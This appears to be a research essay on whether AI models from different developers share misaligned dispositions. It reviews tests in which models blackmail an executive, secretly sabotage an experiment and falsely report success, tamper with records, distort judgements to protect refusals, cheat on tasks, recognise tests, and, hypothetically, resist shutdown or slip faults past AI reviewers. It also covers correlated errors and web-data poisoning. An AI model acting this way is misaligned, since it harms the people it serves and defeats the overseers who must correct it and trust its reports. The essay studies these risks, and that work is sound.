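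They considered three explanations. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded such conduct by mistake, or training in other skills might have had a bad side effect. Or post-training might not have covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on its pretraining prior, the behaviour it had learned to predict for an AI character from its pretraining text. They now think the lack of coverage was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour consisted of ordinary chats, while the test gave the model tools and let it act alone. On this account, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AI characters usually do in such stories.

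Part of the evidence comes from changing the AI character's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the character had a randomly chosen name than when it was named Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. Post-training had taught the model how Claude behaves, and less of that training carried over to other characters.

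The AI in the 2025 blackmail test was called Alex, so every company's model had to play a character that its post-training had never described. If other models respond to names as Claude does, the test pushed them all towards their pretraining priors and made different developers' models look more alike than they are in normal use.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the prior by training a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI characters that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. The stories were not about blackmail, but the model misbehaved significantly less often in tests than a model not trained on them. A larger set of stories and other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

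Anthropic ran a reduced version of its post-training on a smaller model to see whether rewards had caused the problem. If the rewards had encouraged blackmail, misbehaviour should have risen, but it fell slightly and then levelled off, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same research. The run concentrated on alignment data, so it is weaker evidence on whether training in other skills was to blame.

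The best support for the idea of a gap comes from a small change to Anthropic's training exercises. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to exercises in which users make harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the blackmail test and similar ones improved faster than with the unmodified exercises.

None of this proves that stories about evil machines originally caused the behavior. Anthropic blames "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" in a public statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. But the experiments added good stories without removing bad ones, and good examples might help a model whatever made it misbehave. The web also has many accounts of people using secrets as leverage when threatened, so a model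 could have learned blackmail from thrillers and court reports that have nothing to do with AI.

Tice and colleagues removed text about AI from the training data, and misaligned choices fell, which makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible. The two studies' findings are consistent, but Tice and colleagues used small models that answered questions with two options. Kutasov and colleagues used only one company's models, and they warn that other developers' base models may respond differently.

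### The same tests on different developers' models

Anthropic gave its 2025 blackmail test to 16 models, with 100 runs each. The five it put in its main chart came from five companies and blackmailed the executive in 79% to 96% of runs:

- Claude Opus 4: 96%
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 95%
- GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta: 80% each
- DeepSeek-R1: 79%

At rates this high, using models from different developers gives little protection even if the models fail independently. In the same situation, all five would resort to blackmail about 46% of the time (0.96 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.79).

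The result looks less uniform once the other 11 models are included. GPT-4o blackmailed in 15% of runs, Claude Haiku 3.5 in 10% and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in 9%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did, although a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. All of these models were presumably trained on a lot of similar web text. Models from the same company, whether OpenAI or Anthropic, differed about as much as models from different companies did.

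By 2026, models from different companies differed more in their behavior. *Agentic Misalignment in Sub-Frontier Models* ran the blackmail test on seven smaller models. Its sequel covers 22 models from nine developers and adds two scenarios, one about leaking secrets and one about letting an executive die. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the sequel took the harmful action in at most 1% of runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 94%. Results also varied by scenario. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, blackmailed in 71% of runs but let the executive die in only 4%. A small Qwen model never blackmailed but leaked secrets in 49% of runs.

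*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for new failures instead of repeating the old test. In one scenario, an AI agent at a fictional AI laboratory objects to an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to reflect on itself, and its managers overrule it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro zeroed out the file that controlled the experiment, so the training finished normally but changed nothing. Gemini then reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project's leader asked direct questions.

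The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while the other ten models did not do so in any of their 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. All 12 models blocked or changed the experiment without permission in at least two runs and told the team. A second scenario had a company founder ask for help in covering up a suspicious payment to himself, and tested whether the model would tamper with the records. The results for eight models, in runs out of 20, were:

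| Model | Secret interference | Open interference | Tampering with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Different models did badly in different columns, whereas a general tendency to misbehave inherited from the web should have made the same models do badly in all of them. Grok 4.3 rarely interfered with the experiment but nearly always falsified the records, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the worst sabotage result but was among the better models in the fraud test. The models' common willingness to override an operator openly is the best candidate for a shared tendency. It could come from common text about AI welfare, from similar post-training, or from a scenario that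 makes the objection sound reasonable.

These figures are too imprecise to rank the models. A model that never secretly interfered in 20 runs could still do so up to about 16% of the time. Lynch and colleagues had also refined the sabotage scenario against only some of the models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A different version might have elicited secret interference from another company's model but not from Gemini.

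Another of their experiments found a tendency that was much stronger in one company's models. They asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, a Claude model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was always no. They told the models in the prompt that a correct answer would help train such refusals out of future models. Five Claude models gave the wrong answer in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 1% to 14% for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. When they instead told the models that the wrong answer would weaken the refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%.

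The researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, which probably widened the gap between companies. Other companies' models might distort the truth to defend other values. Still, common web text is a poor explanation for a habit that is so much stronger in one developer's models, and Anthropic's post-training is a better one.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Cheating by agents on everyday work is easier to study than blackmail and sabotage, which are rare and dramatic. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, compares cheating across 20 models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each version. An agent cheats if it takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring but not the purpose of the task, or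 if it crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's models varied almost as much as the whole group, since Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A buyer can therefore infer very little about how often a model cheats from the fact that Google made it.

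An earlier test by the UK government's AI Security Institute found rates that were much closer together. The institute gave models cybersecurity tasks and counted any attempt to go beyond a task's scope or break its rules as cheating. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated at least once, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute treats these rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that searched the transcripts may have missed some cases.

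Cheating is probably a poor guide to the influence of web text. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and a model that gets the reward without doing the work will learn to repeat the trick. All the leading developers train this way, so their models could share the habit even if they were trained on entirely different text. The British institute thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not on capability alone.

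### When models have read about the tests

Publishing a test can also make these comparisons less reliable, because any developer's crawler can collect the scenario, along with the code, the press coverage and other models' answers. Later models may then recognise the test. If models from several developers recognise it and behave better as a result, they will all look safer, and a buyer may mistake this for agreement between independent products.

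Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail scenario. Newer models may have been trained on text about the scenario. Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, but that score is weaker evidence of good behavior if the model learned the expected answer from its training data.

A model can recognise a test without having read about it. Haiku 4.5 was pretrained before the test was published, but its system card, which Willison quotes, omits the full results because the model so often said it was being tested. Post-training for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had also included similar scenarios. Anthropic did not use that training for any other production model. It had found that such training lowered the blackmail rate without reducing misbehaviour on its broader tests.

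When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents being in a test, Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, Lynch and colleagues report. That is far below Claude Opus 4's 96%, so recognising the test seems to explain only a small part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement, though suppressing one signal may leave others in place. Models that suspect a test also do not always behave well. Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected one in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, more than any other model, and secretly interfered in seven of those.

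Safety research may become part of the web text it studies. Tice and colleagues have released their synthetic documents, including the misaligned ones, and Lynch and colleagues have put their transcripts online. In the experiment on small models, misaligned examples raised the rate of misaligned behavior only in the situations they described. If that holds for larger models, published transcripts could make a model more likely to repeat the specific failures they show without making it worse in general. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data.

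### Why models from different developers resemble each other

Common web text cannot fully explain how models behave in these tests. Between 2025 and 2026, Claude's blackmail rate fell from 96% to zero and OpenAI's newest models improved almost as much, even though the web still contained stories about rebellious machines. Anthropic, at least, had changed its post-training. The other companies have not explained their results in similar detail.

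A better explanation combines shared text with shared gaps in post-training. The text gives models from every developer similar default behavior, which appears only where post-training has not taught them to behave better. In 2025, several companies began selling agents they had trained mainly for conversation, so their models may have had the same gap. Each company has since filled it at its own pace, and the models' behavior has become less similar.

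Two models misbehave together more often if their developers' post-training leaves the same situations uncovered. Suppose that each developer's post-training covers half of all situations, and that each model misbehaves in 60% of the rest because of the web text it was trained on. Each model then misbehaves in 30% of all situations. If the two developers' gaps are unrelated, a quarter of situations are uncovered for both models, and both misbehave in 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 9% of situations, the same as for two independent models. If the gaps are identical, both misbehave in 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 18% of situations, twice as often.

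In this example, common text determines how badly each model behaves without guidance, but it makes the models fail together more often than chance only if the gaps in their training overlap. Real text would probably add some correlation of its own, because some situations resemble familiar stories more than others do. Gaps are most likely to overlap when the whole industry starts to use models in a new way, before any developer has trained for it. Using a second developer's model may therefore protect a buyer least in new kinds of work, where the buyer also knows least about what could go wrong.

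The design of the tests also explains some of the resemblance. Anthropic wrote the 2025 scenario so that blackmail seemed to be the model's only way to protect its goal. Employees had already failed to change the executive's mind, and nobody else was available to overrule him. This made the models easier to compare, but it also pushed them all towards the same act. None of them misbehaved in a version with no threat and no conflict over goals. High rates under such pressure show that many models had no firm rule against blackmail, but they are weak evidence of how often the models would choose it when they had alternatives.

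Capability is a weaker explanation. Several of the least capable models in the 2025 test had low rates, perhaps because blackmail takes some planning. But *Agentic Misalignment in Sub-Frontier Models* found that Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, blackmailed in 28% of runs, while a Llama model nearly six times as large did so in 3%. Some of the most capable models of 2026 have the lowest rates. Training seems to determine whether a model with enough skill to blackmail does so.

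On this evidence, ordinary web text probably gives base models from different developers a similar bad default in some situations, and post-training can remove most of it, at least on some tests. A hidden disposition would show up in situations that nobody has tested, and how much of the default remains there is unknown.

### How to test the cause across developers

Comparing finished models cannot separate these explanations, because the models differ in training text, post-training and capability all at once. Researchers would have to vary the training text and the post-training separately, in models from more than one developer.

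A small version of the experiment could use two pretraining corpora, each with and without its text about AI, which would require four base models. Putting each model through two post-training recipes would give eight finished models. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours on each run, so four runs would take about 80,000, before any repeats to measure the effect of chance.

A version that needs less compute would start with base models that have already been released. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, aligned documents had almost as much effect on the finished model when they appeared only in the last 1% of base training (15.2% misaligned choices) as when they appeared throughout (13.2%). Researchers could briefly train open models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and others on the same documents, with neutral documents for comparison, and then apply the same post-training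 to all of them. This would show whether the same text moves different developers' models in the same direction, but not how their original web text had affected them, since nobody can remove everything a model has already learned about AI.

Both versions would need unpublished scenarios with several randomly chosen names for the AI. Some scenarios should leave the model an honest way to reach its goal, so that researchers can measure how much of the misbehaviour comes from having no alternative. Researchers should also record which scenarios each model fails, as well as its average failure rate.

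If common web text is the main cause, removing it should reduce failures in the same scenarios for both corpora, whichever post-training recipe is used. If gaps in post-training matter more, models with the same recipe should fail in the same scenarios even when their corpora differ, and filling a gap should stop those failures without any change to the pretraining text. If the test design is responsible, even models trained on almost no text about AI should misbehave, then stop when the scenario offers an acceptable alternative. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether the answer changes with capability.

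## How often models from different developers fail together

Tests of misconduct use a handful of staged scenarios, so they give only a rough idea of how often two models would misbehave at once. Researchers have much more data on ordinary mistakes, because leaderboards keep models' answers to thousands of questions. Models from different companies share far more mistakes than they would if they erred independently, though adding a second or third model often still helps. These mistakes are failures of skill, so they don't by themselves show that the models share hidden dispositions.

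### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It covers 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. On HELM, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each HELM question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

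Kim and colleagues then estimated which factors make a pair of models more likely to match. The last row below adds up their separate estimates for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models well above average in accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

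On HELM, which includes many commercial models, high accuracy mattered about six times as much as a shared developer to the overlap in models' errors. A buyer who moves from one leading developer to another therefore avoids only a small part of the overlap. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

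The chance levels are probably too low, because test writers design some wrong options to tempt people. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each. Two models that err independently would then match 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), not 33%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because it looked attractive. Matching errors can therefore come from tempting options rather than common training, though someone who compares two models' answers will miss the error in either case.

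Accurate models also agree a lot simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA that removes this part of the agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA measures observed agreement by multiplying the probabilities that two models give to each option, adding up the products for each question, and averaging over all questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracy. If both models give the right answer a probability of 80% and there are three wrong options, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ 3, or about 0.65. If two such models agree 75% of the time, their CAPA is about 0.28. Unrelated models score 0, and identical, fully confident models score 1. The formula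 for chance agreement spreads wrong answers evenly over the wrong options, so when both models choose the same tempting wrong option, it still counts as similarity.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in the same band. Average similarity rose with accuracy on both test sets. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding, but both teams used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so HELM provides more independent confirmation.

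The similarity also affects AI judges, which are models that grade other models' work. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the link held after the researchers controlled for the graded model's accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to judges marking wrong answers as right when they would have made the same mistake. In their data, judges overrated most models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company.

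### How many independent opinions a panel contains

A common formula converts error correlation into a number of independent opinions. If n models have an average error correlation of r, then:

independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to judges that picked the better of two responses. They compared leading commercial models with smaller open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine judges that decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

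| Panel of judges | Average error correlation | Independent opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges made from five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When one of them was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time. Adding weaker models to the panel brought in more independent opinions, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges alone.

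Kohli's panel was barely better than its best member on one set of questions and worse on two others. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. But these comparisons use the model that turned out to be best, and a buyer has to choose before seeing the results.

Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, on sentences chosen partly because people disagree about them. In half of the errors that all nine models shared, the models labeled something a contradiction when most annotators did not, possibly because the models applied a stricter definition. Human annotators' disagreements with the majority were less alike, with a comparable figure of 5.8 independent opinions.

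Forecasting gives a higher correlation than any of these panels, but that figure needs more care. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events that had already happened or failed to happen. The average error correlation was 0.77, from which Spiro concludes that the three models are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. (The formula above gives 1.2.)

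Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. Both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome, and this alone creates correlation. Suppose half the events happen and two forecasters independently pick random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts are too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore poor evidence of shared bias. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 points on average.

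Some pairs of leading models are only weakly correlated. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models' deviations on 62 tasks. Most of the models had correlations of about 0.9 with one another, but Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other and less than 0.2 with the rest.

Asking a different model also helps more than asking the same model again. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that errors correlated at 0.80 between repeated answers from a single model and at 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. A panel of three different models beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average.

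### Trading decisions

Most of these tests have a right answer, but Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied decisions about how much of an asset to buy or sell. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied recent price movements, analysts' opinions and the gap between the asset's price and its true value. For each model, they estimated how strongly the price gap affected its trades and subtracted that effect. They then measured how closely what remained of the models' decisions moved together.

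This correlation was higher for more capable pairs. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, but 21 pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the pairs are not independent because each model appears in six of them. What remains after removing the price gap is not necessarily error, since two traders who both react sensibly to the same analyst's report would look correlated on this measure.

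The framework shows why adding models eventually stops helping. If each of N models has leftover variance V and the average correlation is r, then:

variance of the average = (1 − r) × V ÷ N + r × V

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues measured V at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. An unlimited number of models would therefore only about halve the variance, and three models would achieve two-thirds of that reduction.

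In simulated markets, AI traders kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did. Ross and colleagues then gave every AI trader false commentary unanimously stating that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, with instructions to trade on a lower one. In markets with only AI traders, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the level with random traders. Each of these markets contained only copies of a single model, so the result does not show whether a second developer's model would have resisted the false commentary.

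### Programs written by AI agents

Computer programs are a better test of redundancy because researchers can run them on a million inputs and trace each failure to a line of code. Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 missile-interceptor experiment with five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

In the million tests, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times. This would have happened about 115 times if their failures had been independent. Voting in groups of three still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed.

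Diversity explains less of those results than it appears to. Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, and any group with two of them always has a correct majority. Such groups account for 10,296 of the 11,844 perfect groups. Among the other 7,000 groups, where success depended on the programs failing on different inputs, 22% were perfect. One program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for single programs would have been 173 failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program. That still benefits a buyer who cannot tell in advance which program is bad.

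The main shared mistake was geometric. Two of the specification's conditions require checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Using different agents made shared failures only slightly less common. Among pairs of programs that both had faults, 55% of those from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of those from the same agent.

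Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. They calculated how much voting among several programs would improve reliability if the programs failed independently, then measured what fraction of that improvement voting achieved. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of it and groups of five achieved 44%, but the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, whereas independent failures would have raised it to about 95%.

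The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. This is some of the clearest evidence that adding a different model gives protection that a second copy of the same model does not. However, Nogueira and colleagues inspected the code by hand and found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault. Counts of shared failures can therefore make programs look more diverse than they are.

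Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) studied two-program systems that fail only when both programs fail, which is close to an arrangement in which either of two models can stop an action. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, they generated programs for three specifications with 14 models and compared them with programs that people had submitted to an online judge years before AI could write code. Pairing AI-written programs made the system more reliable, especially when the two came from different sources, but the gain depended on the specification, the programming language and the generation settings. Their design assumes that the system can always use the correct program's output, but a disagreement between two models doesn't show which one is correct.

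### What causes the shared errors

Of the causes of shared errors, wrong answer keys are the easiest to overlook. If the key is wrong and two models both answer correctly, they appear to share an error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, and on most of the 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong, the models were far from unanimous in their choice of answer.

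A few wrong labels inflate the measured error correlation more for accurate models, because they account for a larger share of those models' apparent errors. If 5% of the labels are wrong and three judges independently err on 3.3% of cases, each judge will disagree with the labels 8% of the time, and their measured error correlation will be 0.56. Hossain and colleagues found the same disagreement rate and correlation for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The same assumptions would give a correlation of roughly 0.1 between leading and weaker judges, and they found 0.07.

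This means that a correlation that rises with capability could come partly from mistakes in the tests, though it doesn't establish that 5% of the labels were wrong. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But that check used the ten open-weight judges, which were already wrong 37% of the time. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the three leading judges had a correlation of 0.60 and an accuracy of 71%. Bad labels could explain that correlation only if about a quarter of the labels were wrong, or at least contrary to what all three judges would have chosen independently.

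Strict marking can have a similar effect. In Chen's largest test, all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), compared with the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. The best model scored only 84%, oddly low for models of that generation on such problems, so the answer-matching program may have rejected some correct answers.

The format of a test also affects how often models fail together. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 science questions, the number that every model failed rose from none to ten, because models could no longer guess correctly. Some models also favour a particular answer letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that this preference explained the largest pattern in 24 models' errors after accounting for differences in overall skill, but most of the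 effect came from one very small Llama model.

The programs provide the best evidence that models share real mistakes. The circle error is a mistake under any reading of the specification. Ambiguity did cause some of the other failures Ron and colleagues found, such as those about how to measure an angle. Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for the results of Nogueira and colleagues, who chose contest problems for their precise specifications.

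Intrinsic difficulty explains part of the overlap, but apparently not most of it. Kohli used human disagreement to measure difficulty and found that, on the main set of questions, it accounted for 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. People and models may find different things hard, so the true share could be larger. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

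Separating the effect of shared data from those of capability, distillation and common training methods is much harder. Goel and colleagues compared models only across developers, so a company's successive versions could not inflate the results, but one company may still have trained on another's outputs. They found that similarity rose more among instruction-tuned models, which suggests that post-training contributes. Hossain and colleagues tested one form of post-training directly on three small models, and it slightly reduced the correlation.

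Among the leading judges, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as within Google's Gemini family (0.40). If private data and in-house training shaped most errors, the correlation within a company should be much higher than between companies. The similarity points to causes common to the whole industry, but these could be web text, similar methods, similar ability or bad labels, and the correlations don't distinguish between them.

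The only experiments that varied the training data directly were by Bommasani and colleagues, who measured joint errors in small classifiers, and by Li and colleagues. The latter varied the overlap between training sets for larger networks, but measured internal representations instead of errors. None of the studies of language models' errors trained otherwise identical models on separate corpora and compared their mistakes. These figures therefore do not establish the popular claim that models fail together because they were trained on the same web data, although the claim is plausible.

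### From shared errors to shared dispositions

A high error correlation is weak evidence that two models share an aim. A model that computes the wrong circle has failed at a task it was attempting, whereas a hidden disposition concerns what a model does when it could have done otherwise. Models that make the same errors need not have the same dispositions. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 were all in Chen's pool of models that failed the same problems, yet they behaved very differently in the sabotage and fraud tests.

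A low correlation is equally weak evidence that models don't share a hidden disposition, because a shared backdoor with a rare trigger barely changes the correlation. Even if the trigger appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary tasks, a tester needs about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Spiro used 568 questions, and Kim and colleagues used at most 14,042 on either leaderboard.

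Larger samples would not solve the whole problem, because most studies report averages over pairs of models. Chen proves that such averages cannot determine how often three or more models all fail together. Each of these groups of three has the same failure rates for single models and for pairs:

| How the failures overlap | Each model fails | Each pair fails together | All three fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
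| Each pair fails on different inputs | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| All failures are independent | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| All pairs fail on the same inputs | 10% | 1% | 1% |

In the last row, some inputs make every model fail at once, as a shared trigger would. The pairwise error correlation is zero for all three groups, so a buyer who looked only at that number would consider them equally safe.

Models can also misbehave together without sharing a disposition. The AI traders that sold an underpriced asset did so because they had all read the same misleading commentary, not because they had a hidden aim. A tester who sees several models do the same harmful thing would have to remove or change what the models have just read before attributing the behavior to their training.

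If shared web text causes most of the mistakes that different developers' models have in common, a high error correlation suggests that text on the web can reach several models and change them in the same way, as poisoned text would have to. The correlation is not evidence about poisoning if it comes from similar ability or faulty answer keys. No study has separated these causes, so the figures should hardly change anyone's estimate of how likely two developers' models are to share a backdoor.

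Shared errors matter more for whether one model would notice another's misconduct. A model with a hidden aim could sabotage a program by inserting a kind of fault that a second model tends to overlook, such as the wrong circle, and the second model, with no hidden aim of its own, might approve it in good faith. The bias that Goel and colleagues found in AI judges would make this easier, since judges are most lenient towards models whose mistakes resemble their own. The risk is probably greatest for subtle technical work, where even an honest model could have made the same mistake. Shared errors in geometry are a poor guide to whether a second model would catch an openly harmful command, which does not depend on this sort of blind spot.

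## When a second developer's model helps against a hidden disposition

How much a second developer's model helps depends on where a hidden disposition came from and how the organisation uses the second model. The organisation can give both models the same task and compare their answers, or have one model review the other's work or training data. It can also keep the second model in reserve and switch to it if the first causes trouble. Or it can rely on there being several developers to prevent any one hidden aim from controlling everything.

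The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| Source of the disposition | Comparing answers | Reviewing work | Switching supplier | Market of several developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering inside one developer | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong, unless that developer dominates |
| One developer's own training | Strong | Strong, though the reviewer has its own faults | Good, though the new model has its own faults | Strong, unless that developer dominates |
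| Common web text | Partial, and weakest in new kinds of work | Partial, because the reviewer may excuse the same habit | Partial, but easy to test first | Weak against similar misbehaviour, better against a single aim |
| Poison on the public web | Weak if both models have it | Depends on what the reviewer reads and what the poison taught it | Uncertain, but testable once someone finds the trigger | Weak |

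### Faults in one developer's models

In all four uses, a second developer's model helps most against tampering, because tampering usually affects only one company's models. When the trigger appears, the other company's model does the task normally, so the two models' answers differ. If that model reviews the tampered model's work, it has no planted disposition to approve it. Switching to it removes the backdoor, though someone still has to recheck the first model's earlier work. Across the whole market, the attacker's aim can prevail only if the affected developer supplies most of the important systems.

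A second developer's model may not help if a state has insiders at several companies, or if the disposition spreads when one developer trains on another's output. In the experiments on distillation, backdoors with rare triggers mostly did not transfer, but a bias in favor of a particular target did.

A tendency from one developer's own training is nearly as easy to expose. For example, comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with almost any rival would have exposed its tendency to interfere secretly with an experiment. Switching models is a less complete remedy here. A customer who left Gemini 3.1 Pro for Grok 4.3 to avoid the secret interference would have got a model that tampered with records far more often. Developers also copy one another's methods, and a method they all use will have side effects in all their models.

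### Faults that several developers share

If two developers' models learned the same tendency from shared web text, comparing their outputs, having one review the other's work, or switching between them helps when one developer's post-training covers the situation and the other's does not. That difference is least likely in new kinds of work. A buyer who switches because of such a tendency can at least test each candidate first on the task where the problem appeared, since the tendency doesn't need a secret trigger.

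If models from five companies all tend to resist being shut down, having separate developers still gives some protection, because each model is presumably protecting itself and has no obvious reason to help the others. No single aim would prevail, but many systems could become hard to switch off at the same time. It is also uncertain whether each model would protect only itself, because all 12 models in the AI laboratory scenario sometimes interfered openly with an experiment on a different model.

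Poisoned data on the public web is harder to deal with, because one attacker can give several developers' models the same behaviour. This is worse for the market as a whole than a shared bad habit, since the same attacker could exploit every affected model. Until a buyer knows the trigger, they cannot tell whether switching models would help. Once they find it, they can easily try it on every candidate, though this will not reveal another backdoor with a different trigger.

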